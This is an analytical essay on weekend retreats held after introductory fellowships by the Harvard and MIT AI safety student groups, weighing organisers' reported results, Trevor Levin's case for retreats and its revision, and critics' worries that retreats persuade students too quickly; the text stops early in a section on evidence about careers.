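# Weekend retreats after introductory fellowships in university AI safety groups

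## What the Harvard and MIT retreats are and what their organisers reported

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm, including catastrophe, from advanced AI. Students at many universities now run AI safety groups. Most recruit through an introductory reading group, and some follow it with a retreat, a residential event of two or more days away from campus where students spend time with each other and with people who already work in the field. The Harvard and MIT groups have run retreats together, which they also call workshops, since at least autumn 2022, when their organisers described two of them as "unusually impactful".

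### The intro fellowship

The reading group, called an intro fellowship, is a course of about eight to ten weekly meetings that introduces students to AI safety. Despite the name, it is neither a job nor a grant. *Get Involved*, the autumn 2026 programme page of MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), describes a typical one. About ten fellows meet weekly for eight weeks with two facilitators, eat dinner, and have no work between meetings. They cover the direction of AI development, the evidence that AI systems can pursue goals their makers did not intend, technical remedies, policy, and careers. The Harvard group, AISST, runs a similar course. According to its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, more than a hundred people have applied in a typical semester, and about half get in.

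Groups put this much work into a reading course because it is how they find their members. The clearest figures come from Georgia Tech, where Yixiong and Parv estimated in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* that over 90% of organisers and engaged members had once been fellows, while under 20% of fellows became engaged members. Organisers then have to decide what to offer the keen minority at the end of term. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative said in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025 2026* that it had struggled with this, and that fellows who finish the course have no "obvious next thing" to do. A retreat is one option.

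### Two groups and their parent

The Harvard group began in spring 2022 as the Harvard AI Safety Team, or HAIST. Its founder, undergraduate Alexander Davies, told The Harvard Crimson in March 2023 that he wanted the intellectual community he had lacked when he first became interested in AI safety. The MIT group, MAIA, began the same year. At the start of that autumn, the two groups were hardly separate, and about 15 Harvard and MIT students met weekly to read papers. Three months later, they had become two large student organisations that shared programmes and organisers.

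HAIST has since renamed itself the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), sometime between March 2023, when the Crimson still used the old name, and 2024, when Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning* used the new one. Both groups now have the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a nonprofit, as their fiscal sponsor, meaning that it receives and administers money on their behalf. Four people founded CBAI at the end of 2022, and its *Announcing the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* gives their first names as Kuhan, Trevor, Xander and Alexandra. Kuhan and Trevor had just organised the autumn retreats.

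Neither group is an effective altruism (EA) group, but both have close ties to EA, a movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways of doing good. In 2022 the organisers deliberately pitched AI safety as an interesting technical problem first and a moral cause second, and they thought the pitch worked. MAIA receives funding from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker with roots in EA that was formerly called Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative AI Safety Field Building* records a recommendation of $1.17 million for the two groups' operating costs. The organisers published their 2022 results on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early debate about AI risk took place. A student could complete the programme without caring about EA, though most of the people who paid for it and advised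 on it did care.

### Autumn 2022

Nearly everything on record about the first joint retreats comes from *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, which the organisers of the two groups (HAIST and MAIA) posted in late 2022, near the end of term. They wrote it partly to help other student groups and partly to recruit, and it closes with appeals for mentors, staff, bootcamp applicants and visiting researchers.

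The introductory fellowship that autumn drew over 230 applicants. About 130 enrolled, in 13 weekly groups, and about 60 of them (roughly 46%) were still attending when the update came out. The organisers had extended a seven-week curriculum by Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, to ten two-hour meetings so that everyone could do the reading during the sessions. All but one of the facilitators had done research on their group's topic.

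The organisers counted retention at MIT among their mistakes. They blamed a late start, the lack of an office, fewer friends joining together, and perhaps a local dislike of reading groups. They also suspected that they had left the best material too late, because many fellows' favourite part was recent work on the inner workings of neural networks, which came in weeks seven and eight, after many others had left. But MIT's 46% retention is probably close to normal for a free course with no credit attached. Georgia Tech's technical groups finished 2025–26 at about half their starting size. A smaller pair of governance reading groups at Harvard and MIT kept 14 of 15 people in the same autumn, though a commenter guessed that most of those had arrived already interested.

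The drop-out figure is relevant here because the people who had lost interest had left the fellowship before the retreats took place. An organiser, replying to questions beneath the post, said the retreats were held "at the end of the semester".

Trevor Levin and Kuhan Jeyapragasan organised the two retreats. Levin was no neutral party, having argued publicly that spring that university groups should hold more of them. Across both events 85 different people came. The organisers listed "many of our most engaged intro fellows", the facilitators of the discussion groups, research mentors, and guests from six organisations:

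- Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory
- OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies
- Lightcone, which runs LessWrong
- Global Challenges Project, which runs workshops on catastrophic risk for students
- Open Philanthropy

The groups' existing members seem to have attended too, since the organiser who replied to questions said the retreats were one of only two real offerings for full members that term.

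HAIST and MAIA called the retreats "unusually impactful (even compared to other retreats)" for two reasons. At each retreat, "multiple participants" indicated that they were significantly more likely to pursue careers in AI alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) or in related fields such as governance, policy and outreach. Many attendees also expressed interest in staying involved with the groups and followed up about it, some because they wanted to help organise. The organisers added that several guests had received very positive feedback and had, they thought, "accelerated several careers".

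The organisers used "many" for the modest claim about staying in touch with a student club, but "multiple" for the claim about careers, which could mean three people or thirty. They published no survey counts. They also didn't say how many of the 85 attendees were intro fellows, the group that matters most, because a weekend cannot win over a mentor who already works on alignment. The number of fellows must have been well below 85, since the total included facilitators, mentors, members and guests from six organisations. The organisers have published no later follow-up. Their update appeared within weeks of the retreats at most, so it records only what people said, shortly after attending, that they might do.

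The reported results may also reflect who was invited. If the organisers chose the most engaged of the 60 or so fellows who had lasted the term, many of those students were probably already leaning towards the field. Their outcomes could then show a selection effect, a difference that arises because keener people attended and not because the event changed them. Participants reportedly felt *more* likely to pursue such careers, which is some evidence of change, but this is their own account, passed on by the people who ran the event.

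The organisers opened the update with a list of five "important things that worked": well-targeted outreach, the Harvard office, leaders with research experience, the weekly reading groups, and a great deal of organisers' time. Retreats are not on the list. They appear further down, in the catalogue of the term's activities, in a remark that newer students often cite conversations with professionals as highly important, and in an invitation to researchers to "visit us, especially during retreats". The omission may mean little, because the list reads as advice on running a group from week to week, and the organisers may not have thought of two weekends at the end of term. But if they had been sure that the retreats had done more than anything else, they would presumably have put them at the top.

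The time organisers spent on the retreats is equally hard to isolate. More than a dozen organisers each spent over ten hours a week on the term's work, several of them close to full time, but that work also included the reading groups and opening an office. The organisers warned that smaller groups would not have this capacity.

One commenter, who was helping to run a group at Stanford, said the retreats seemed huge by the standards of university EA groups, "more like mini-conferences", and wondered whether smaller and more selective events would have let people get to know each other better. Eighty-five different people attended over two weekends, so the average attendance was at least 42, and higher if anyone went twice. A student can meet everybody at a gathering of fifteen, but with 42 or more people the organisers have to decide who talks to whom or leave it to chance.

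### The retreats since then

In February 2023 the groups offered a three-day workshop on AI governance in Washington. *Apply to HAIST/MAIA's AI Governance Workshop in DC (Feb 17-20)* describes a programme of reading and discussion, question sessions and social events with professionals, and a role-play of public and private responses to an AI crisis. MAIA states that the two groups now run weekend retreats together every semester for students, professors and professionals. At past retreats, participants have built a transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) from scratch and replicated published papers.

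CBAI's spring 2026 job advertisement, *Workshops and Events Lead*, describes retreats held five times per academic year in Essex, a small town north-east of Boston, each with about 40 participants and 10 guests. CBAI wanted to run eight a year, which would increase the number of student places from about 200 to about 320 annually. The organisers appear to have settled the commenter's question about size in favour of big events, since 50 people is no smaller than the average in 2022.

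In 2022, two people organised the retreats alongside their other work. Organising them now takes up half of a full-time paid post. The person in that post chooses participants jointly with the student groups, invites guests, designs sessions and collects feedback. The duties also include "career programming", so the organisers intend the retreats to influence participants' careers.

Two recent retreats show what the weekends contain. CAIAC's *News*, the events page of Columbia's AI safety group, has an entry for one in Essex in April 2025 with six speakers:

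- David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University
- Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin
- Kevin Liu, from the OpenAI team that prepares for severe risks
- Neev Parikh of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do
- Sam Marks of Anthropic
- Cody Rushing of Redwood Research

Marks organised the intro fellowship at Harvard and MIT in autumn 2022. He later came back as a guest from one of the companies whose staff had visited the retreats that term. The Columbia students met groups from Harvard, MIT, Boston University and Georgia Tech, and remembered the weekend as relaxing.

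The fullest account of a programme is a blog post, *Are we cooked?* (2026), by a Carnegie Mellon student who attended in late March 2026. On Friday evening, after a meal, Ross Nordby of Anthropic gave an interactive talk in which the audience wrote down their probabilities of an AI catastrophe that killed a billion people or more, under a series of scenarios such as different kinds of regulation. Saturday consisted of talks by people from industry, nonprofits and field-building, small-group discussions, and one-to-ones (private conversations between two attendees, usually about ideas or career plans). Bau spoke again, as did Sydney Von Arx of METR, Aryan Bhatt of Redwood Research and Tzu Kit Chan of Atlas Computing. The student spent almost every minute from ten in the morning until five the next morning thinking or in conversation. Sunday was similar and included a talk by Eric Gan of Redwood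 Research. On the bus back to the MIT campus, attendees kept arguing about careers and how soon very powerful AI might arrive.

Redwood Research and Anthropic sent people in 2022, 2025 and 2026. Fewer academics come. Two of the six speakers in 2025 were professors, and the Carnegie Mellon student counted only one talk from academia on the Saturday in 2026. Students therefore hear about careers in AI safety mostly from people at AI companies and at nonprofits working on the same problems.

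The students have changed more than the guests. In 2022, judging by the organisers' description, they were the two groups' own fellows and members. AISST's intro fellows still attend, but now alongside undergraduates from AI safety clubs at other universities, graduate students, and professionals moving into the field. The Carnegie Mellon student wrote that participants usually come through a reading group at their own college and that organisers generally cover the costs. Half of what the organisers reported in 2022 concerned attendees who followed up about staying involved with HAIST and MAIA. Many of today's participants live too far away to do that; someone who flies in from Pittsburgh, for example, cannot easily visit the Harvard Square office the following week.

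## Why organisers think a weekend away works

HAIST and MAIA's update praised the autumn retreats but did not explain why a weekend should affect anyone's career. Trevor Levin, one of the two people who ran them, had published an explanation that April. In *University Groups Should Do More Retreats*, Levin (2022) told university EA groups that retreats should be a top priority, "maybe the top priority", and that they were massively more effective than intro fellowships or visiting speakers. He was writing for EA groups in general, so he hoped retreats would lead students to take EA seriously when choosing a career, whether in AI safety or another field.

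Levin relied mostly on conversations at EA conferences. People kept telling him that they had more or less accepted EA's arguments about which problems matter most, but had carried on with their existing plans until they went on a retreat and realised they ought to change their lives. Others already had a plan that EAs would approve of, and came back wanting to work harder or on something more important. He had also seen misunderstandings last through a whole intro fellowship and then clear up at a retreat.

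Such stories are easy to find at an EA conference, but it is hard to judge there how common they are, because people who went on a retreat and then lost interest in EA are unlikely to attend. Michael Chen, who commented on the essay, reported making many connections at retreats and conferences but not becoming significantly more motivated or ambitious.

### From agreeing to acting

According to Levin, students are used to discussing ideas in class without supposing that they should act on them. An intro fellowship has readings and discussion questions like any other seminar, so students treat it like one. A student can argue capably that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe and still apply for a job at a bank afterwards.

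Levin thinks high-achieving students choose careers mainly by identity, so more arguments would not necessarily help. He used himself as an example. He had thought of himself as a public policy generalist and planned from there. He had to feel safe giving up that identity before he could ask where he might do the most good.

Organisers expect a weekend away to help in several ways. It gives students time to think about their careers, which many have been vaguely meaning to do. One-to-ones help each student move from a general question about the world to what they will do next year. Students also make friends, whose support some people need before they act on what they believe. If professionals come, students can see what a career in the field looks like and get introductions.

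Chen asked whether a series of one-to-ones on campus, perhaps on scenic walks, could achieve most of this with less effort. Levin agreed that walks were the closest substitute, but he thought they would provide well under 80% of the value, even per hour of organisers' time, because they lacked "sustained interaction in a self-contained social world".

In another forum comment, Levin suggested that organisers make changing one's mind less threatening by visibly and happily changing their own, so that newcomers don't feel they are the only ones expected to learn. Levin also suggested that experienced members challenge each other in front of newcomers, to show that nobody is expected to memorise a set of doctrines. This is good advice, but it only works if organisers are really willing to concede when a first-year student has the better argument.

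### The design he recommended

Levin's design follows from this explanation, though he didn't spell out a reason for every part:

- Fewer than half of those attending should be newcomers. Conversation in free time then tends to turn to EA without anyone scheduling it.
- People should stay at least one night and preferably two. He gave no separate reason, but a day trip would leave little time for sustained conversation.
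- There should be plenty of time for one-to-ones, including long walks, because walkers naturally split into twos and threes.
- An evening should include a structured reflection, such as Hamming circles, in which members of a small group take turns getting help with an important problem of their own. This gets people to reconsider their plans in company.
- Organisers should leave unstructured time and provide one obvious room to spend it in, so that people keep running into each other.
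- Natural surroundings, especially a visible horizon, seem to help people reflect.
- Somebody other than the person leading sessions should handle logistics, since nobody can run a discussion while driving to collect lunch.

He also wanted the sessions to convey that ambitious students can make a difference to global problems. He was less sure about inviting professionals, because they make a retreat more exciting and give newer people careers to imitate, but make it slower to plan and raise the stakes. He suggested about one professional for every ten attendees, even if they only came for a few hours. The retreats that CBAI now runs in Essex have about twice that share.

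Levin later edited the essay, including its description of whom to invite. He now asks for people who are "already pretty knowledgeable about EA". According to a commenter who quoted the essay the day it appeared, he originally asked for people "already 'on board'" with EA, including a few "moderately charismatic people" who gave it great weight in their decisions. The change matters because knowledgeable guests can tell a student what is wrong with an argument, while guests selected for conviction may or may not be able to.

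The Harvard EA group used this design for its spring 2022 weekend, which Levin outlined in the comments. Fifty people registered and about 32 came.

| When | Programme |
|---|---|
| Friday evening | Arrivals, informal time, board games |
| Saturday morning | Opening session, hikes, informal time |
| Saturday afternoon | Three slots, each with walks in pairs as an alternative to group sessions, including workshops on AI policy and forecasting |
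| Saturday evening | Hamming circles, then informal time around a hot tub and fire pit |
| Sunday morning | Walks and informal time |
| Sunday afternoon | Career reflection, closing session, departure |

A student could have skipped every workshop on Saturday afternoon and spent the time walking and talking. The career session came near the end, after nearly two days of conversation. The organisers didn't try to get professionals to attend, partly because the group already had plenty of enthusiastic members and partly because they thought casual time was probably very valuable. The joint retreats in Essex have many more talks by outsiders, so they rely more on the part of the design Levin was least confident in.

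### Before or after the reading group

Levin advised holding retreats in the first few weeks of a semester or on a long weekend, ideally in autumn, when students' schedules are unsettled and they are open to new activities. A few months later, he helped run the Harvard and MIT retreats at the end of the semester instead.

Two pieces of his advice conflict. He wanted newcomers to be a minority, and he counted as a newcomer anyone who had neither finished an introductory syllabus nor studied the subject in depth on their own. A student who joins an intro fellowship in September cannot have finished it by early October. An established group can avoid this problem by inviting the previous year's fellows, but the Harvard and MIT groups were still tiny when that autumn began, so they had to wait if they wanted a retreat full of prepared students.

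A retreat held after the reading group falls at the end of the semester, when students are busy, and the holidays can interrupt whatever the weekend started, although the organisers did have a machine learning bootcamp to offer next, in January 2023. The advantage of waiting is that students have weeks to meet the main arguments, look for objections and decide whether they are interested before anyone asks what they plan to do with their lives. The later date also fits Levin's explanation better, because the people in his stories already half-believed something and had not acted on it, which isn't true of somebody who first hears about AI risk on the Friday evening.

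HAIST and MAIA shortened the preparation for their February 2023 workshop in Washington. Harvard and MIT students who had not previously engaged much with catastrophic AI risk were to attend three two-hour reading sessions first, a total of six hours compared with twenty in the autumn fellowship. The workshop also fell on a long weekend, as Levin had advised. Retreats for people who have just finished an intro fellowship have since become a standard suggestion. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2024), a nonprofit that supports EA groups, gives such a retreat, devoted to career plans, as its example of one with a clear objective.

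### How many people he thought it changed

Chen also asked how many participants significantly change their plans. Levin answered "Not with much confidence" and guessed that the median attendee gets slightly more into EA, while perhaps 5 to 10% change their priorities substantially. He had run retreats and liked them, but he cited no survey and did not account for students who would have changed course anyway.

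Levin's guess would mean two or three of the 32 people at the Harvard weekend. Among the 85 who attended the two retreats that autumn, it would mean nine at most, which is compatible with the organisers' vague "multiple participants". If he was right, most students change little, and the case for retreats depends on a handful of people who would barely affect an average survey score.

His example of a substantial change also fits awkwardly with his explanation. The essay says retreats help people live by values they already hold. In the comments, he described a student who went from seeing EA as an interesting approach to climate policy to being alarmed about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). That student adopted a new view of which problems matter most, which is more than finding the resolve to act on an old belief. A weekend that changes what people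 believe needs a stronger defence than one that helps them stop procrastinating, because they may not have had time to check the reasons for their new beliefs.

Levin experienced both kinds of change himself. After one retreat, he moved organising EA groups from a sideline to one of his top two priorities. After another, called Icecone, his expected career shifted from biosecurity to AI policy or building up EA. He followed through, co-founding CBAI and later joining Open Philanthropy to work on AI governance. However, he is a single case and was already committed to EA.

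### The 2023 revision

In August 2023, after the two joint retreats and the Washington workshop, Levin wrote that he basically no longer endorsed the essay as written. He now thought groups should mainly encourage people to learn a lot and become excellent at things the world needs, mostly by making campus a good place for co-working and discussion. He changed his mind partly because of what he thought had made HAIST successful, and partly because of a critique by a former president of Columbia's EA group that had linked to his essay unfavourably. Levin said in a comment that the criticism had "some merit". He went further in his note at the top of the essay, saying it was right about the part retreats played in EA groups' problems.

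HAIST's experience supports the change of emphasis. HAIST and MAIA thought the Harvard office had led to many more interactions between members and intro fellows than would otherwise have happened. Newcomers met experienced people there at weekly socials, and researchers who couldn't come to the retreats answered questions at the office. Over a term, students could therefore get most of what Levin had wanted from a weekend without the self-contained social world, and they could look up startling claims between visits.

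Levin also came to think that retreats cost more than he had realised. He therefore thought an event needed a subject, a defined audience and an explanation of how it would achieve its aim, which general bonding for a university group did not provide. His example was bringing early-career people interested in AI policy to Washington to meet people who work on it. The February 2023 workshop was similar, and Levin co-wrote HAIST and MAIA's announcement of it.

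The revision was a smaller change of view than it looks. Levin had already run a policy retreat in Washington before he wrote the essay. In April 2022 he guessed that its balance of costs and benefits would prove better than the Harvard weekend's, even though it took much longer to organise, unless policy work turned out to have very little value.

Later work on EA retreats supports a similar view. In *Insights and Best Practices for CEA Group Support-Funded Retreats*, Farestvedt (2024) studied 15 retreats through interviews and feedback surveys, and recommended choosing an objective first and then the audience and content to suit it. Attendees most often valued deeper connections, and mentioned progress on career plans less often. Farestvedt describes a slower process than Levin does, in which acquaintances become friends, feel at home in the group, stay for longer and eventually do more.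 But groups generally ran the surveys on the last day, when attendees could report new friendships but it was too early to judge any effect on their careers. Farestvedt also thought that a few people might account for more of the value than the study had captured, which would fit Levin's guess.

Levin's last complaint was about the word "retreat". He preferred "workshop", because the events he had run generally had enough content to justify the name. An event called a workshop can still be run much like a retreat. HAIST's *AI Policy Workshop* took participants to a retreat centre in Essex for two nights, according to a schedule whose dates fit 2024. On the Friday they had dinner, an opening session and a talk by Levin on AI safety strategy, then free time until late.

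Levin still thought groups should consider such events, depending on their capacity and their members' needs. He no longer claimed that retreats should come first, but he never said that they fail to change people. His explanation remains plausible for students who have done the reading and have nobody nearby to discuss it with. Before the weekend, the Carnegie Mellon student who wrote *Are we cooked?* had never spoken with people who were really part of the AI safety community. Afterward, the student still planned to go to graduate school but was considering working in industry or at a nonprofit laboratory first.

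The argument is weaker for students at Harvard and MIT. MAIA offers its members an office open 24 hours a day, weekly research discussions and small-group conversations with visiting researchers. One recent visitor was Aryan Bhatt of Redwood Research. The Carnegie Mellon student had to fly to Boston to hear him.

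## Why critics say retreats persuade people too quickly

Dave Banerjee, the former Columbia organiser who helped change Levin's mind, had just resigned as president of the university's EA group and stepped away from the movement. *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (Banerjee, 2023) listed several complaints, including how much money he had received for running a student club. The complaint that mattered to Levin was about how people come to believe ideas at retreats, though Banerjee allowed that the ideas themselves may be true.

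### Banerjee's first retreat

Banerjee took Columbia's EA intro fellowship in the spring of his first year and loved it. When he asked the organisers how to get more involved, they pointed him to an EA conference in San Francisco and to a retreat for longtermists, people who think improving the far future is a moral priority. He went to both, three months after first getting involved. He had about thirty one-to-one meetings at the conference and felt welcome there.

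At the retreat he felt lost. People kept discussing ideas he knew nothing about, so he nodded and occasionally said "that makes sense". After each one-to-one he reminded himself not to change his mind too much. But almost everyone he met told him AI safety was the most important problem, and by the end he believed it too. He went home calling himself a longtermist who prioritised AI safety.

Agreement among many clever people deserves some weight if they reached their views separately. People at a longtermist retreat mostly didn't, since they read the same things and talk to each other, and the organisers probably invited many of them because they already held such views. The twentieth person to tell Banerjee that AI safety mattered most therefore added very little evidence to what the first had given him, although it must have felt like more.

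Several months later, he decided that he had been "duped". He had been rereading criticisms of EA, including *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, which warned that student groups were trying to engage newcomers in ways that undermined careful thinking and drove away many of the people EA most needed.

### Why newcomers end up agreeing

Banerjee points first to the setting, an unfamiliar place among people the newcomer would like to impress. Disagreeing with an organiser attracts attention, so newcomers tend to keep quiet, and some hide their doubts to belong. One commenter replied that this matched their own retreat "almost disconcertingly" and that they had felt like the only person there who experienced it. If several attendees have doubts but each feels alone, both they and the organisers will think everyone else agrees.

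Newcomers at a retreat hear confident claims about subjects they know little about. On campus, they could go home and read the other side. Banerjee described five days of arguments for AI safety, when it wouldn't have made sense to stay in your room reading counterarguments because the whole point was to talk to people. Newcomers who can't check a claim can only stay confused or trust the person making it. Banerjee thinks they end up trusting, and leave far too confident in everything they have heard.

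Jessica McCurdy, who led the Centre for Effective Altruism's work with university groups, replied to him in the comments. She agreed that retreats were "high-variance", but she disagreed that they work mainly by disabling what Banerjee had called people's "epistemic immune system". Like Levin, she valued the time to think and the chance to meet people who had already acted on the ideas.

McCurdy and Banerjee are talking about different uses of time. A weekend without coursework is a good time for students to work out what follows from something they already believe. Finding out whether the belief is true is hard to do there, because it takes reading and some time alone, and organisers who follow Levin's design try to keep people in conversation. Both could be right about the same retreat, depending on what each student believed on arrival.

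Levin wanted to break students' habit of discussing ideas without acting on them, but Banerjee thinks the habit protects them. He quoted the blogger Scott Alexander, who advised most people to learn to take ideas seriously only after they have learned every other skill for telling which ideas are correct. A first-year student who can't yet tell clever arguments from good ones may be sensible to hear a clever argument for changing careers and do nothing about it.

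One commenter defended a certain amount of pressure. They thought some people can live stably either by doing normal things or by taking ideas seriously, and that these people often need a push to move from the first to the second and are often grateful for it afterwards. But their gratitude is weak evidence that the push was right, because people whose friends talk them into a mistake are also grateful until they notice it. Banerjee might well have praised his own retreat on the flight home. The commenter admitted that other people hold such beliefs only because those around them do, but wasn't sure this was bad overall if they went on to do useful work.

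Finally, critics argue that by the time newcomers get home and can read the other side, the new belief has become their starting point, and counterarguments have to overcome it. Friends and colleagues also reward the belief. Banerjee gained standing at EA events by saying he cared about AI safety. When he later said he might not, people expected him to explain himself.

Several commenters had found that senior EAs did the opposite, pressing them to defend their concern about AI or not taking them seriously when their reasoning was sloppy. One suggested that group leaders and other students were instead the ones who rewarded agreement without asking for reasons. McCurdy advised keeping other communities to go back to. She had often felt out of place at her first retreats, which were very intense. She didn't regret going, but was glad to have people at home who would challenge the ideas.

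Some reading and a few months were enough to dislodge Banerjee's belief. He has since returned to AI safety. *Dave Banerjee*, a profile published by the research training programme MATS, describes his work at a think tank on preventing extreme concentrations of power, including the threat of AI models with secret loyalties. He had never said that AI safety was unimportant, only that he had accepted its importance for bad reasons, so his return doesn't vindicate the retreat.

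### The retreat that convinced nobody

As president, Banerjee ran his own retreat for students from Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the University of Pennsylvania, all of whom were taking an EA intro fellowship or had just finished one. He ran it partly because he thought good community builders were supposed to. People got on well, but he went home feeling that he had failed because he hadn't convinced anyone to take EA seriously. He realized that he had been trying to convince people even though he knew that wasn't necessarily the goal.

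This story counts against the strongest version of Banerjee's argument. His guests were away from home in a new social setting, but none of them converted. The obvious difference from the first retreat, where a crowd of believers changed Banerjee's mind, is that everybody at this one was new. Levin had advised keeping newcomers below half so that conversation would keep turning to EA, and the two retreats suggest that he was right about the effect. Two events can't settle much, but if the mix of people matters more than the isolation, Levin's design works because of the same feature that Banerjee finds objectionable.

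William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found EA, suggested in a comment that organisers come to feel as Banerjee did because they want their group to succeed, and new AI safety researchers are much easier to count than people who have thought deeply and reached their own conclusions. He added that someone who believes the world is about to end will see a person who disagrees as useless at best.

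HAIST and MAIA, the AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT, judged their retreats by participants' career intentions and continued involvement. A student who thought hard all weekend and concluded that AI safety was not for them would not count as a success on either measure, even if that was the right decision.

Banerjee described how this preference affected students in a fellowship he was facilitating. In the last week, he asked five participants which problem was most pressing. Two said AI safety, two said global health and one said climate change. He urged the two who said AI safety to apply for conferences, advanced fellowships and Global Challenges Project workshops. He did not follow up with the other three.

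He now thinks he should have worried about the two who chose AI safety, since neither had a background in AI. Commenters objected, with some justice, that nobody expects students who choose climate change to have a degree in climate science, and that two out of five is hardly groupthink. One suggested asking instead whether students can explain their reasons in their own words or only repeat phrases they have heard. This test is fairer, and organisers can apply it to both believers and sceptics.

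Later that month, a forum post raised similar worries about AI safety outreach. Its author had drafted it in December 2022, around the time of the first Harvard and MIT retreats. They feared that students skim the readings, defer to the facilitator and leave believing conclusions they cannot defend. Many people doing outreach are not experts either, and may, for example, cite a survey of researchers' fears about AI without mentioning how widely the researchers disagree.

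The post recommended several remedies:

- Ask a participant to summarise the argument before the group discusses it, and check whether people can argue strongly for it and against it.
- Invite disagreement, and answer it seriously instead of welcoming every idea equally.
- Don't go into conversations with the aim of persuading.
- Do the reading during meetings, which HAIST and MAIA were already doing.

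The author conceded that people might do useful work without understanding for themselves why AI safety matters. This seems optimistic for research, where someone who misunderstands the danger can easily spend years on the wrong problem.

Most of these remedies suit a weekly reading group better than a retreat. A facilitator with ten students around a table can ask for a summary. Nobody facilitates the conversations students have on a walk or at two in the morning, so they hear objections only if the other person raises them. A commenter on Banerjee's essay suggested that retreat facilitators should behave like philosophy lecturers, who care more about students understanding both sides than about them agreeing. This is easier for lecturers because they don't usually finish by asking students to reconsider their careers.

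### The comparison with rationality workshops

Another commenter had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian nonprofit that runs residential workshops on reasoning and decision-making. The commenter wrote that CFAR deliberately created the same kind of intensity to make people more open to changing their minds. They had always considered this risky, but thought it acceptable because CFAR used it to teach people how to think better and never to promote a conclusion. Although many of the staff were extremely worried about existential risk, the commenter had never heard anyone there discuss applying the techniques to AI safety. They became much less willing to see the university programmes continue after learning that student groups were using a similar atmosphere to promote a particular cause.

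The distinction is a good one, but CFAR observed it less well than the commenter believed. Anna Salamon, who helped lead CFAR's workshops between 2012 and 2020, wrote in *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025) that she was frightened about AI risk all the time and attended the workshops partly to make progress on it. She was most interested in participants who might do good AI safety work, give money or spread the group's culture. She now thinks that she and her colleagues were trying to do something "to" their guests, and that they presented themselves as having more authority on how to think than they deserved. Most of CFAR's donations in those years came from people concerned about AI risk, often because CFAR recruited for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit.

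CFAR and MIRI also ran some workshops that openly combined the two aims. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes four days of rationality training mixed with sessions on forecasting and the technical problems of AI risk.

The commenter may well be right that nobody promoted AI safety in the classes they saw. If so, Salamon's account is more worrying, because it means instructors can steer people just by taking more interest in some than in others. HAIST and MAIA gave "special attention" to participants who combined technical skill with strong interest in the ideas, and introduced them to leading professionals. This is sensible because professionals have limited time, and a well-informed sceptic could qualify for this attention. But ambitious students will notice that enthusiasm gets them introductions.

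Salamon now tries not to work at influencing people unless she works equally hard at listening to them and is willing to let them change her. This standard is more useful to the organisers of an AI safety retreat than a rule against promoting conclusions. They could hardly follow such a rule, because they have already concluded that catastrophic risks from AI are important enough to spend a weekend teaching students about them.

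### How far the argument applies at Harvard and MIT

Banerjee wrote mostly from experience at Columbia, supplemented by conversations with organisers at other selective American universities. An organiser at the University of Waterloo in Canada, whose group ran no intro fellowships and paid nobody, had seen none of the problems he described. Banerjee's examples were also EA retreats, and he complained that people who came to explore how to do good found everybody steering them towards one answer. That complaint does not apply to the first Harvard and MIT weekends, because the people who attended had joined groups that were openly about AI safety. MacAskill thought AI safety should have its own movement for a related reason, to leave EA room for other causes. Another commenter worried that separate groups would have even less variety of opinion, which seems likely, since nobody attends an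 AI safety retreat to argue for other causes.

The Harvard and MIT students were also better prepared. Banerjee had finished an intro fellowship before his retreat, so he would not have counted as a newcomer by Levin's definition, but in his summary of the eight-week course, which he knowingly exaggerated, only one week is about AI. The Harvard and MIT fellows of autumn 2022 had spent a whole term on AI safety. They had met the main claims before any guest repeated them over dinner, and had had weeks to look for replies. Banerjee's point about having no time to check is therefore much weaker for them. It applies more to the Washington workshop the following February, for which newcomers read far less.

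Reading does not persuade everyone either. An organiser at the University of Southern California, commenting on the HAIST and MAIA update, reported that many members of the AI safety group there still weren't convinced that advanced AI threatened human survival this century. The organiser responded by planning more discussion of the argument for that threat. This may be good teaching, but it is also what one would expect from MacAskill's comment.

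Banerjee suspected that he was overestimating how much facilitators influence fellows, and that people become highly engaged mainly because their views were already close to EA's. If the same is true of the keen students whom HAIST and MAIA brought to their retreats, the weekends misled fewer people than a critic would fear and changed fewer careers than the organisers hoped.

Students may also find it hard to disagree with the guests. In 2022, students from Harvard and MIT at least knew some of the other attendees from their reading groups, whereas someone who now flies in alone is in a situation closer to Banerjee's. The guests came mostly from organisations that work on AI safety and included possible employers and a major funder. A programmer who attended a MIRI workshop while MIRI was considering hiring him later described how awkward it was to talk openly about his feelings there. Few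 students are applying for a job when they attend a retreat, but many hope to apply for one later.

Dissent is possible. The Carnegie Mellon student who wrote *Are we cooked?* clashed with people on the last day over the likely effects of AI, and went home still thinking that the field concentrates too much on extinction. HAIST and MAIA also held a debate in autumn 2022 on whether research into training AI systems with human feedback did more good than harm. But the people in that debate all thought the danger was real, and a student who doubts the danger has fewer allies. Organisers could help by inviting some well-informed sceptics as guests. MacAskill noted in his comment that most researchers at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre with close ties to EA, were sceptical at the time that AI posed an existential risk.

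## What the evidence shows about careers, beliefs and costs

Very little of the evidence on retreats comes from Harvard and MIT. Organisers elsewhere have published more, but most of them ran EA retreats, conferences or reading groups, so their figures mainly suggest what a weekend retreat in Essex could plausibly do.

### Whether retreats change careers

Because of the selection effect, every attendee of a retreat could go on to work in AI safety without the retreat having influenced any of them. This would happen if organisers invited only students who had already decided to enter the field. Real retreats are less extreme, but organisers look for the keenest people they can find, and the better they choose, the harder it is to judge the retreat's effect from attendees' later careers.

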